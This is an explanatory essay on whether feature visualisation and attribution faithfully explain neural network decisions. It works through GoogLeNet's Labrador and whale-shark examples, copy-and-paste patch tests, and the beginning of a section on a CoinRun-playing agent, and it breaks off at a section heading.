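# Feature visualisation and attribution combined: do they explain a neural network's decisions, or fit a story to a known result?

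## Feature visualisation, attribution and what makes an explanation faithful

Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of techniques for studying how neural networks work. Feature visualisation produces a picture of what part of a network responds to. Attribution estimates how much each input or internal part contributed to a particular output. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a label. Used together, they produce explanations in ordinary words, such as "the network detected floppy ears, and that raised its score for Labrador retriever". Such an explanation is easy to accept because anyone can see that the photograph shows a dog with floppy ears. Readers need to know how each technique arrives at its result to judge whether the explanation describes the network's computation or merely fits an answer they already knew.

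### Layers, channels and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds them up and passes on the results, usually after replacing negative sums with zero (a step called ReLU). In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a layer runs the same set of detectors at every position of the image. Each detector is called a channel, and the number it produces at one position is an activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the channel. Its example is GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to the textbook chapter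 *Learned Features*. Channels in early layers respond mostly to edges and simple textures, while those in later layers respond mostly to parts of objects and whole objects.

The last layer gives every class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations usually concern the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "Labrador" can rise just because the scores of other breeds fall.

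A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If the gradient of the Labrador score with respect to some activation is 2, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Feature visualisation and most attribution methods keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to pixels or activations.

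### Pictures of what a channel responds to

The simplest way to find out what a channel responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. These dataset examples are real images, and they can also be chosen to show moderate activations. But things often appear together in photographs. If a channel's top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both, as *Learned Features* points out.

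Optimised feature visualisation builds an image x from scratch to make a(x) − R(x) as large as possible. Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen channel, summed over positions, when the network receives x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x looks less like a natural image.

1. Start from random noise.
2. Jitter the image: shift, scale or rotate it slightly at random.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) − R(x) with respect to every pixel.
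4. Change each pixel a little in the direction that raises a(x) − R(x).
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat a few thousand times.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* with 2,560 optimisation steps, shifts of up to 16 pixels and then of up to 8 more, rescaling by up to 5 per cent and rotation by up to 5 degrees. They list no explicit penalty. They adjusted spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours rather than raw pixels, which seems to reduce fine-grained noise, though they could not tell whether this acts as a true constraint or only speeds up the search. This choice and the jitter together serve the purpose of R.

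Without regularisation, optimising an image to activate a channel produces fine, meaningless patterns that the channel nevertheless responds to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered in small ways that fool a classifier, and trace them partly to layers that skip or pool positions. Every remedy has a drawback. Blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. A generative model trained on photographs gives the most realistic pictures, but then it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. The 2017 method is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts it because naive optimisation gives the same high-frequency artefacts. *VITAL* (2025) changes the objective from maximising one activation to finding an image whose activations have a similar distribution to those of real reference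 images.

An optimised picture usually shows one extreme case, which can mislead. For one GoogLeNet channel, the picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture was a better description, and the dataset examples supported it, since they included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single name describes it well.

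### Estimates of contribution

Feature visualisations alone don't explain a decision, because they don't show whether the output depends on the feature. A floppy-ear channel can be highly active on a photograph while the Labrador score hardly depends on it, and its visualisation would look the same if the score depended on it heavily. Linking the channel to the output requires attribution.

The simplest kind of attribution is activation times gradient. For a channel with activation aᵢ and a class score y, the estimated contribution is aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ, so an activation of 3 with a gradient of 2 gets an attribution of 6. If the score were linear in the activation, ablating the channel (setting its activation to zero) would lower the score by exactly 6. Ablation is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to the input or the internals to see how the output changes. Real networks are nonlinear,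 so activation times gradient extrapolates from the slope at a single point. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used this method and said that almost any other could replace it. They considered attribution between adjacent layers well founded, because the mapping there is close to linear, and were more tentative about layers further apart.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looks at the slope along a whole path. The analyst picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The attribution to input i is

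(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the change in the input multiplied by the average gradient along the way. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that channel. Then it adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for the networks VGG and AlexNet, which software enlarges and lays over the photograph as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

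A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's decision, but not what the network detected there. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their map easily finds the cat in a picture but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". A bright patch on the side of a dog's head could mean that the network responded to an ear, a patch of fur or a shadow. Feature visualisation seems suited to filling this gap, and in 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built an interface that shows a picture for each channel beside its attribution. The combination works only if both the picture and the attribution are right. The interface's designers themselves worried about whether a channel means the same thing from one image to the next, and whether any present attribution method can be trusted.

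### Two inputs, several correct answers

The second worry is easiest to see in a function small enough to work out by hand, such as f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), which adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a tiny network of this form to show a weakness of several methods.

When a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so min(1, a + b) outputs 1 and is flat around this point. Both gradients are 0, so activation times gradient gives 0 to each input. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero raises the two inputs together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until the sum reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so each input gets 0.5, and the two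 attributions add up to the output of 1.

These results are consistent. A small change in a would make no difference. The output doesn't need a as long as b is present, but it does need one of them. If the two are to share the credit for the rise from zero, equal shares are fair. It is a mistake to read an attribution of 0 as meaning that the network ignores the input.

A useful comparison is the product a × b, the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods.

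| At a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 for each input | 1 for each input |
| Removing one input | output stays at 1 | output falls to 0 |
| Removing both inputs | output falls to 0 | output falls to 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 for each input | 0.5 for each input |

Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit in both functions, so the attributions don't show that either input suffices in one function while both are necessary in the other. The attributions also depend on the baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) for the product, the first input gets no credit and the second gets all of it. Both comparisons are valid. Different methods' explanations of the same prediction also differ widely on real models. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation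 between such explanations was below 0.5.

Large networks contain a lot of the kind of redundancy seen in min(1, a + b). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It cites ablations that changed nothing because other pathways compensated. So if ablating one channel doesn't change the score, that is weak evidence that the channel played no part.

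### Faithful and plausible

The usual vocabulary for judging explanations comes from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

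A network's "reasoning" is hard to observe, so in practice an explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes closely enough to predict the effects of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, judged by how well it answers a stated set of questions about the network. If the Labrador explanation is faithful, suppressing the floppy-ear channel should lower the Labrador score, and so should painting over the ears. For min(1, a + b), "each input contributed half" correctly predicts the effect of removing both inputs but not of removing one. Whether that explanation is faithful depends on which interventions the user cares about, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies them.

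Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better because they would learn when to trust the model, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Scoring a heatmap by whether it falls on the labelled object also fails to measure faithfulness. In Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. A score based on the butterfly's outline would count that as an error, but the network may well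 have used the leaf.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since anything simpler than the network leaves something out. They want researchers to assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems right, but it has proved hard to do. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

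### What "tuned after the fact" can mean

An explanation is fitted after the fact when someone chooses its method, settings, example or wording already knowing the answer it is supposed to give. Critics of interpretability research often say its explanations are "tuned" in this way. This criticism covers three practices, which differ in what the person changes.

**Selecting what to show.** An analyst with thousands of channels and many photographs can publish only the ones that make a good story. This need not be dishonest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert state in a caption that they hand-picked one set of pictures for interpretability. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, formally define the practice for counterfactual explanations, which state what change to an input would have changed the decision.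 An explanation is cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In their loan example, the explanation that changes the fewest features alters the applicant's income and gender. A lender who prefers not to mention gender can look through the candidates and then announce a different criterion, overall distance. An explanation that leaves gender unchanged then ranks first, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both criteria are reasonable, so an auditor will struggle to object. Hinns and colleagues found such selection hard to detect even with full access to the procedure.

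Researchers can adjust an attribution method's settings until the heatmap looks meaningful. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used four attribution methods to explain a single prediction, "match stick", and changed one setting at a time. All twelve heatmaps differed, and for one method, a new random seed was enough to change the heatmap. Smoothing makes heatmaps easier to read, but it also made an ordinary classifier's maps look more like those of a different classifier trained to resist adversarial noise, so a cleaner map is not evidence of a more faithful explanation.

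Feature visualisation has a similar problem. The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, in an essay also called *Feature Visualization*, observes that researchers adjust the optimiser that alters the pixels, and keep the changes that make the pictures more intelligible to them. The group accepts this as exploratory work, but denies that the results are then evidence that networks learn intelligible features. The objection has force against that general conclusion, but less against a claim about one channel if the researchers fixed their settings beforehand on other channels, because they could not then have fitted the settings to that channel.

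**Altering the network.** Someone can train or choose a network whose explanations look good, without changing the explanation method. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed training networks with feedback from an interpretability interface, but warned that a network optimised to look right in the interface might mislead its makers. Choosing a model can be enough, without any retraining on explanations. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) automatically searched ordinary models for 23 tabular datasets to find ones that were more accurate than a baseline and in which the baseline's most important feature had dropped out of the top three. They found none in the time available for about a third of the datasets, while for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. The attribution scores in such a case may describe the chosen model quite accurately, but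 it is misleading to report them without mentioning that other models, equally good at the task, would have produced different explanations.

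## Explaining GoogLeNet's classifications of a dog and a whale

The explanation about floppy ears and the Labrador comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also chose their network, using GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They said so near the start and supplied code for trying the same techniques on other networks. One of their examples is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, with "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" as competing labels.

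A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined pictures and attribution on a larger scale in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, using activations from a million photographs. They predicted from the result that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make GoogLeNet classify the image as "great white shark", and it did. The whale explanation led to a prediction that could have failed, so it is easier to test than the dog explanation, which accounts for an answer that everyone already knew.

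### Pictures in place of numbers

In the cube of activations, a neuron is one channel at one position. Knowing that neuron 538 has an activation of 2 doesn't help anyone, even an expert. A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a feature visualisation of its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation size. For a position on the puppy's head, the top entries might look like a floppy ear, a snout and fur. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used optimised pictures because dataset examples can also show things that merely tend to accompany the feature.

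A person chooses the names for the channels, whereas the activations come from the network and the pictures from an optimiser. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that naming a channel loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths of ear and surroundings. "Floppy ear" fairly describes all of them, so the phrase "the floppy-ear detector" doesn't identify a particular one.

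The same technique can depict everything a layer computes at one position. Optimisation produces an image that matches the whole set of activations there, rather than one that maximises a single channel. Repeating this for every position gives a grid of small pictures laid out like the original photograph, and the interface enlarges the pictures where activations are strong. In early layers the grid for the puppy and kitten shows edges and textures, while in later layers it shows ears, snouts and legs. The grid doesn't show whether any of these things affected the label.

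### A channel attribution with three channels

The article connects the pictures to the label using activation times gradient, which estimates the contribution of each cell in the cube. Summing these estimates across all channels at one position gives a spatial attribution, which can be drawn as a heatmap. Summing them across all positions for one channel gives a channel attribution.

In an invented example, a layer has only three channels and two positions, one on the puppy's head and one on the kitten's. The gradients are the same at both positions, to keep the arithmetic short.

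| Channel | Activation, puppy | Activation, kitten | Gradient of Labrador score | Gradient of tiger cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pointed ear | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The floppy-ear channel has a total activation of 4, so it contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 to the Labrador score and 4 × (−0.5) = −2 to the tiger cat score. The other channels' contributions are calculated the same way.

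| Channel | Contribution to Labrador | Contribution to tiger cat | Labrador minus tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| Pointed ear | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The fur channel has the highest total activation but does nothing to separate the two classes, so it would come first in a list sorted by activation and last in one sorted by how strongly each channel favours one class over the other. The floppy-ear channel favours Labrador by 8 and the pointed-ear channel favours tiger cat by 6, so Labrador scores 2 higher. Adding up by position instead gives the puppy's head 7.5 for Labrador and −0.5 for tiger cat, and the kitten's head −0.5 for Labrador and 5.5 for tiger cat. A heatmap drawn from these numbers would pick out the two animals but wouldn't show that their ears made the difference.

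The table also implies that, if the scores were linear in the activations, ablating the floppy-ear channel would change the label by lowering the Labrador score from 7 to 1 and raising the tiger cat score from 5 to 7. The arithmetic would be the same if that channel actually responded to brown fabric, because the name "floppy ear" comes entirely from the picture.

The article applies the same calculation between layers, replacing the class score with the activation of a channel in a later layer to find which earlier channels raised it. A user can click on the floppy-ear channel to see the lower-level channels that contributed most to it and the higher-level channels that it supports most. To show spatial attribution for all 1,000 classes at once, the interface compresses each position's 1,000 contributions into a colour, so that positions with similar colours support similar classes.

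Without correction, these maps are noisy and show a checkerboard pattern. This happens because GoogLeNet's max-pooling steps pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the gradient goes entirely to that one. To keep the noise from dominating their demonstrations, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues shared the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations, then cancelled the remaining checkerboard.

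The change affects the attribution values as well as the map's appearance. For example, a max-pooling step with inputs 5 and 4 outputs 5. The true gradients are 1 and 0, giving contributions of 5 and 0. The smoothed gradients are 5/9 and 4/9, giving about 2.8 and 1.8. Removing the 5 would lower the output by 1, to 4, and removing the 4 would change nothing. Neither version predicts the effect of removing an input, and the smoothed version doesn't predict the effect of a tiny change either. The smoothed version does produce a more readable map, and the article discloses the adjustment and links to the code.

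### Grouping channels and positions

GoogLeNet has hundreds of channels in a layer and tens of thousands of neurons, far too many to read one by one. Many of them are active together, so the article groups them by non-negative matrix factorisation. This method first flattens the cube into a table V with one row for each position and one column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to V:

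V ≈ WH.

Each row of H describes a group by how much of each channel it contains. W records how strongly each group is present at each position. Optimisation can then produce an image of each group, and a group's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its parts. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found that forbidding negative entries gave groups that seemed more independent and more meaningful, but that described the activations less efficiently.

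In the invented example, V has the rows (4, 0, 3) for the puppy's head and (0, 2, 3) for the kitten's. If the analyst asks for two groups, one factorisation that reproduces the activations exactly uses these two rows as the groups, and the explanation is that a dog's head competed with a cat's head. With three groups, another exact factorisation keeps floppy ears, pointed ears and fur separate, and the explanation is that one kind of ear outweighed another. By choosing the number of groups, the analyst also chooses how detailed the explanation is.

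The groups also apply to only one photograph, so the method has to find new ones for each image. Another choice is whether the factorisation approximates the activations, which favours what the network detected, or the attributions, which favours what affected the output. The article's main diagram of groups uses activations. To compare several layers, the researchers also adjusted the factorisation so that groups in early layers would combine neatly into groups in later ones, but they said they were not confident that this was the best way to do it.

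### The case for the Labrador explanation

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* concludes from these parts that a floppy-ear detector helped GoogLeNet classify an image as a Labrador retriever. In Google's announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan compare the technique to an MRI scan and say that detecting a floppy ear increases the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Naming two breeds weakens the explanation a little, because a feature that supports both explains why the network preferred a dog to a cat, but not why it preferred a Labrador to a beagle.

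The article calls its interfaces speculative and does not test their explanations quantitatively. It does not report how the Labrador score changes when the floppy-ear channel is ablated or the ears are painted over, or how often similar explanations hold for other photographs. Ablating one channel might make little difference because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors and the others would remain. Similarly, when a and b are both 1, setting a to 0 leaves min(1, a + b) unchanged. A better test would ablate all the floppy-ear detectors and compare the result with ablating the same number of other, equally active channels.

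Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues respond to the two worries about the interface in a section on trustworthiness. To check that GoogLeNet's neurons have consistent meanings, they had made pictures without a generative model, looked at real images that produced a range of activations, and optimised varied images for the same neuron. Many neurons passed these checks, but others responded to a mixture of things. For those neurons, they suggest showing several pictures or looking for combinations of neurons with a cleaner meaning. They also argue that it can be useful to think of a neuron as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one.

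That last argument is reasonable when describing a channel in general, but weaker when explaining a single decision. If a channel responds to ears nine times out of ten, "floppy-ear detector" is a good name for it, but it is still false to say that it detected floppy ears in the tenth photograph. The interface partly guards against this mistake, because hovering over a channel shows where in the photograph it was active.

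When inputs interact, the credit that attribution gives each one can depend on the path along which the analyst imagines them changing, as it did for a × b when the baseline moved. The article accepts this and suggests that an interface could display how much the path matters. For layers that are not adjacent, it relies on the observation that attributions from high-level features were much more consistent than attributions from the input, but gives no measurements to support this.

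They remark that almost any other attribution method would do, which is fair if the purpose is to show what an interface could look like, since the layout would stay the same. But the claim that a floppy-ear detector helped the classification depends on the attribution values, and for the function min(1, a + b), switching methods can change an input's contribution from 0 to 0.5. Distill, the online journal that published the article, lists three published reviews of it, by Qiqi Yan (a co-inventor of integrated gradients), Guillaume Alain and an anonymous reviewer.

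### From one photograph to an atlas

A semantic dictionary describes one photograph at a time. With the activation atlas, Carter and colleagues tried to show in a single picture everything that a layer commonly represents. They made atlases for several layers of GoogLeNet.

1. Run a million randomly chosen training photographs through the network. For each one, record the activations of all channels at a single random position, avoiding the edges.
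2. Place these million lists of numbers on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations that fall in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average.
5. For each recorded activation, estimate its contribution to every class by activation times gradient. Average these contributions within the cell, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

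Step 4 differs slightly from ordinary feature visualisation. If v is the average for a cell and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the optimiser maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ.

This is the dot product h · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine factors penalise images that produce strong activations in the wrong proportions. Carter and colleagues found that this worked better, and that rescaling the activations to even out their spread also helped, though they did not fully understand why.

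The atlas of a middle layer has recognisable regions. Animal heads lie in one corner, with fur, legs and the ground below them, then beaches and water. People, text and fruit have their own areas. Cells that look like open water support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", although no animal is visible in them. This suggests that the background helps the network classify sea animals.

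Averaging can also mislead, because an average activation may be one that no photograph ever produced. If half the activations in a cell support a class and the other half count against it, the cell will show a contribution near zero. Carter and colleagues report that the result can be very sensitive to the settings of the mapping algorithm, and that a badly chosen grid can hide important features. They also tried standard clustering methods, which by construction produce averages close to real groups of activations. They rejected these methods partly because the pictures were subjectively worse and harder to interpret, and partly because a grid lets the user zoom in. The first reason is about how easy the pictures are to interpret, which has no bearing on whether they are accurate.

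### A baseball and a grey whale

Carter and colleagues also used an atlas to compare two classes. They kept the activations that contributed strongly to either class and arranged them from left to right by the difference between the two contributions. In a comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", an icon at the far right represents activations that contributed much more to the shark than to the whale.

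One such icon looked like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues inferred that GoogLeNet used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. The detector also appeared in the atlas of the last layer before the class scores, where it supported various kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. The class scores are linear in that layer's activations, so activation times gradient gives the exact contribution, regardless of the path.

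If this reading was correct, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should raise the score for the shark. A small baseball pasted into the photograph changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Both results fit the idea that one detector contributes to both classes, since a larger ball would also activate the network's other baseball features.

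Two more comparisons led to similar tests. In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", an icon on the "scuba diver" side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues suggested that the network used part of its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks, and they pasted an object resembling the icon into a photograph of a snorkeller. In the third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the "wok" side. Pasting in noodles was less effective at lowering the score for "frying pan", as the researchers had reason to expect, because the noodle icons were nearer to the middle of the comparison. This weaker result is some of the better evidence for the method, because it suggests that the size of the difference in attribution helps predict the size of the effect.

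A single photograph is weak evidence, so the team tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the one the team had predicted in about two out of five images. When the team could choose whichever of the four corners and whichever size worked best, the rate rose to about one in two. Choosing the best of several attempts will raise the rate for any patch that sometimes works, so two in five is the better estimate of how often the prediction holds.

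They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that they weren't simply covering up the whale. This control rules out that possibility, but it can't show whether an orange, a golf ball or a red and white box would have worked as well, because noise differs from a baseball in almost every respect. If an orange did just as well, the explanation about teeth and stitching would be wrong even though its prediction came true.

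OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* presents the technique as a way to discover unanticipated faults, including strange errors that arise when two classes share a feature. The baseball example supports that claim well. Few people would have thought to paste a baseball into a picture of a whale, and Carter and colleagues say the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them. One such discovery does not establish how reliable the atlas is as a guide. The researchers acknowledge that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that some icons have no effect, and that they tested only one network.

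### Copy-and-paste tests on other networks

Later researchers used the same test but made the prediction in different ways. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas instead of pictures. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, and compared the regions where each neuron was highly active with human labels of what those regions contained. They then used a search to build the formula that best matched each neuron's active regions. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

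That neuron was a major contributor to "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas predicted that making the water blue would change the label, and the network switched to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". They varied the size and position of the pasted objects and found that the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small. Pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. They give no success rate over many photographs.

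Mu and Andreas also tried their altered images on three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water misled many of the networks, while the igloo had no consistent effect across them. They conclude that the first error reflects a bias in the training data and the second a quirk of the network they had studied. If blue water has the same effect on networks whose neurons nobody inspected, someone who knew only the training photographs might have predicted it. The igloo result is therefore better evidence for the explanation of the particular neuron, although it is less general.

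The formulas fitted the neurons' activity only loosely. Fit is usually measured as the area where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one of these holds, so a perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. An explanation can therefore give a correct prediction while missing most of a neuron's behaviour. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

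Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, adjusted the internal activations of an image generator until it produced patches that made a classifier label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network's classification changed from "bee", with 55 per cent confidence, to "fly", with 97 per cent.

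The extra step with a natural photograph matters because an optimised patch may fool a network through a pattern that people don't notice, rather than through its circles. A real traffic light has the circles but probably not the hidden pattern, so the fact that it also fooled the network suggests that the circles matter. The same reasoning applies to the baseball, since the icon in the atlas was also an optimised picture.

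For comparison, the 2021 team also produced ordinary feature visualisations of the two classes, an approach inspired by the atlas. The pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light. In a second case, a blue object made the network label an Indian elephant as an African one, and the pictures of the two elephant classes showed no sign of that either. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues suggest this is because a picture of a class shows what is typical of it, whereas their patches show what would make the network mistake a bee for a fly. This limitation applies to pictures of whole classes and doesn't count directly against the atlas, which sorts features by how they separate two classes.

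### How surprising is a successful patch?

A successful prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that the prediction would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong. In copy-and-paste tests, this depends on how often pasting in an arbitrary object would change the label. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) provides the best evidence on this, because it replaced human judgement with an automatic search and ran it thousands of times.

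Their program optimises patches to cause a chosen mistake, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network. It discards images that already resemble the target class, according to the network's top ten labels. It tests the 300 closest matches on photographs of the original class and keeps the ten that work best. The program found successful patches for all nine of the earlier ImageNet examples known to the researchers, including three from the activation atlas. In most cases, the patches resembled the features that people had already identified. Because a different method found similar features in a different network, the atlas examples are less likely to be artefacts of one map or one network.

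The researchers then applied the program to 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. In all but one pair, at least one of the ten patches changed the network's label for at least one photograph to the target. A single striking photograph is therefore weak evidence, because for similar classes, such as two kinds of whale or two insects, some object almost certainly causes the mistake, and a patient person could find it without understanding the network.

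Patches that work consistently are much rarer. Of the 50,000 patches that the program selected, 3,451, or 6.9 per cent, succeeded on at least half of the photographs. As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of real images of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4 per cent reached the same level. So even patches showing the target class usually fail to change the label on half of the photographs, and patches showing unrelated-looking objects reach that level about two-thirds as often. The ten atlas patches' rate of two in five images is respectable by comparison, although the comparison is rough because the networks, patch sizes and selection methods all differ.

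Results were much poorer for dissimilar classes. The team tried to get items of clothing classified as traffic-related objects, using 1,000 patches across 100 pairs of classes, and only one patch succeeded on at least half of the photographs. A baseball can change a classification from whale to shark more easily than from whale to teapot, because the two animals share most of their features and a modest change in either score can reverse their order.

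An automatic search finds patches without human trial and error, but people still have to explain why they work. For some mistakes, the patches that the program found had an obvious theme, such as the cats that made the network mistake envelopes for cartons. The theme wasn't obvious in the patches that made it mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of brown dog. They contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and people couldn't tell by looking which of these mattered. Naming a common feature at this stage only describes patches already known to work. To test whether the feature predicts which patches work, someone would need to collect new images with and without it, and check whether only those with it cause the mistake.

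None of the image tests described here directly manipulated the internal feature supposed to cause the mistake. The whale experiment shows that adding a baseball can change GoogLeNet's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". To test whether a shared detector for teeth and stitching is responsible, the researchers could have suppressed that detector while leaving the baseball in the photograph. If the label returned to "grey whale", and suppressing other detectors of similar strength did not have this effect, the explanation would have much better support.

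The papers differ in how fully they report failures. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that some icons had no effect but don't say how many they tried before arriving at the ten patches. Mu and Andreas show examples that worked, along with the sizes and positions at which they stopped working. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used only ten natural patches for nearly every kind of mistake, and they illustrate each one with the six photographs, out of 50, on which the patch most raised confidence in the wrong answer. They also include an attempt to make traffic lights look like flies, which is counted as a failure in the 2022 paper with the same first author. Only Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell report success rates for every patch their procedure selected, but their program had already discarded the 290 weakest of each 300 candidates.

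## Explaining and editing an agent that plays CoinRun

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues went beyond copy-and-paste tests by altering features inside a network that plays the video game CoinRun. They identified features using dataset examples and attribution, deleted two of them, and counted how often the edited agents died. The deaths largely matched what their labels for those two features predicted. Another feature appeared to detect the coin that the agent was trained to collect, and attribution showed it raising the agent's forecast of success, as expected. When other researchers moved the coin the following year, the agent ran past it.

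### The game and the agent's two outputs

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, each level has a single coin, always at the end, and the agent gets a reward only for collecting it. Touching an obstacle, such as a stationary buzzsaw or an enemy that moves left and right, kills the agent. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

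Hilton's agent is a convolutional network that receives one 64 × 64 image of the game at a time. It has no memory, so the game draws the agent's speed in the corner of the image as two grey squares. The team trained the agent for about 2 billion time steps by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely.

The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions, and the software draws the next action from these probabilities. The value estimate forecasts future reward, discounted by 0.1 per cent for every step of delay. If the coin counts as 1 and the agent is certain to reach it in 100 steps, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The value estimate is used during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but it doesn't choose actions. The two outputs share every layer except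 the last, but they can still be inconsistent with each other.

### Why optimised pictures failed

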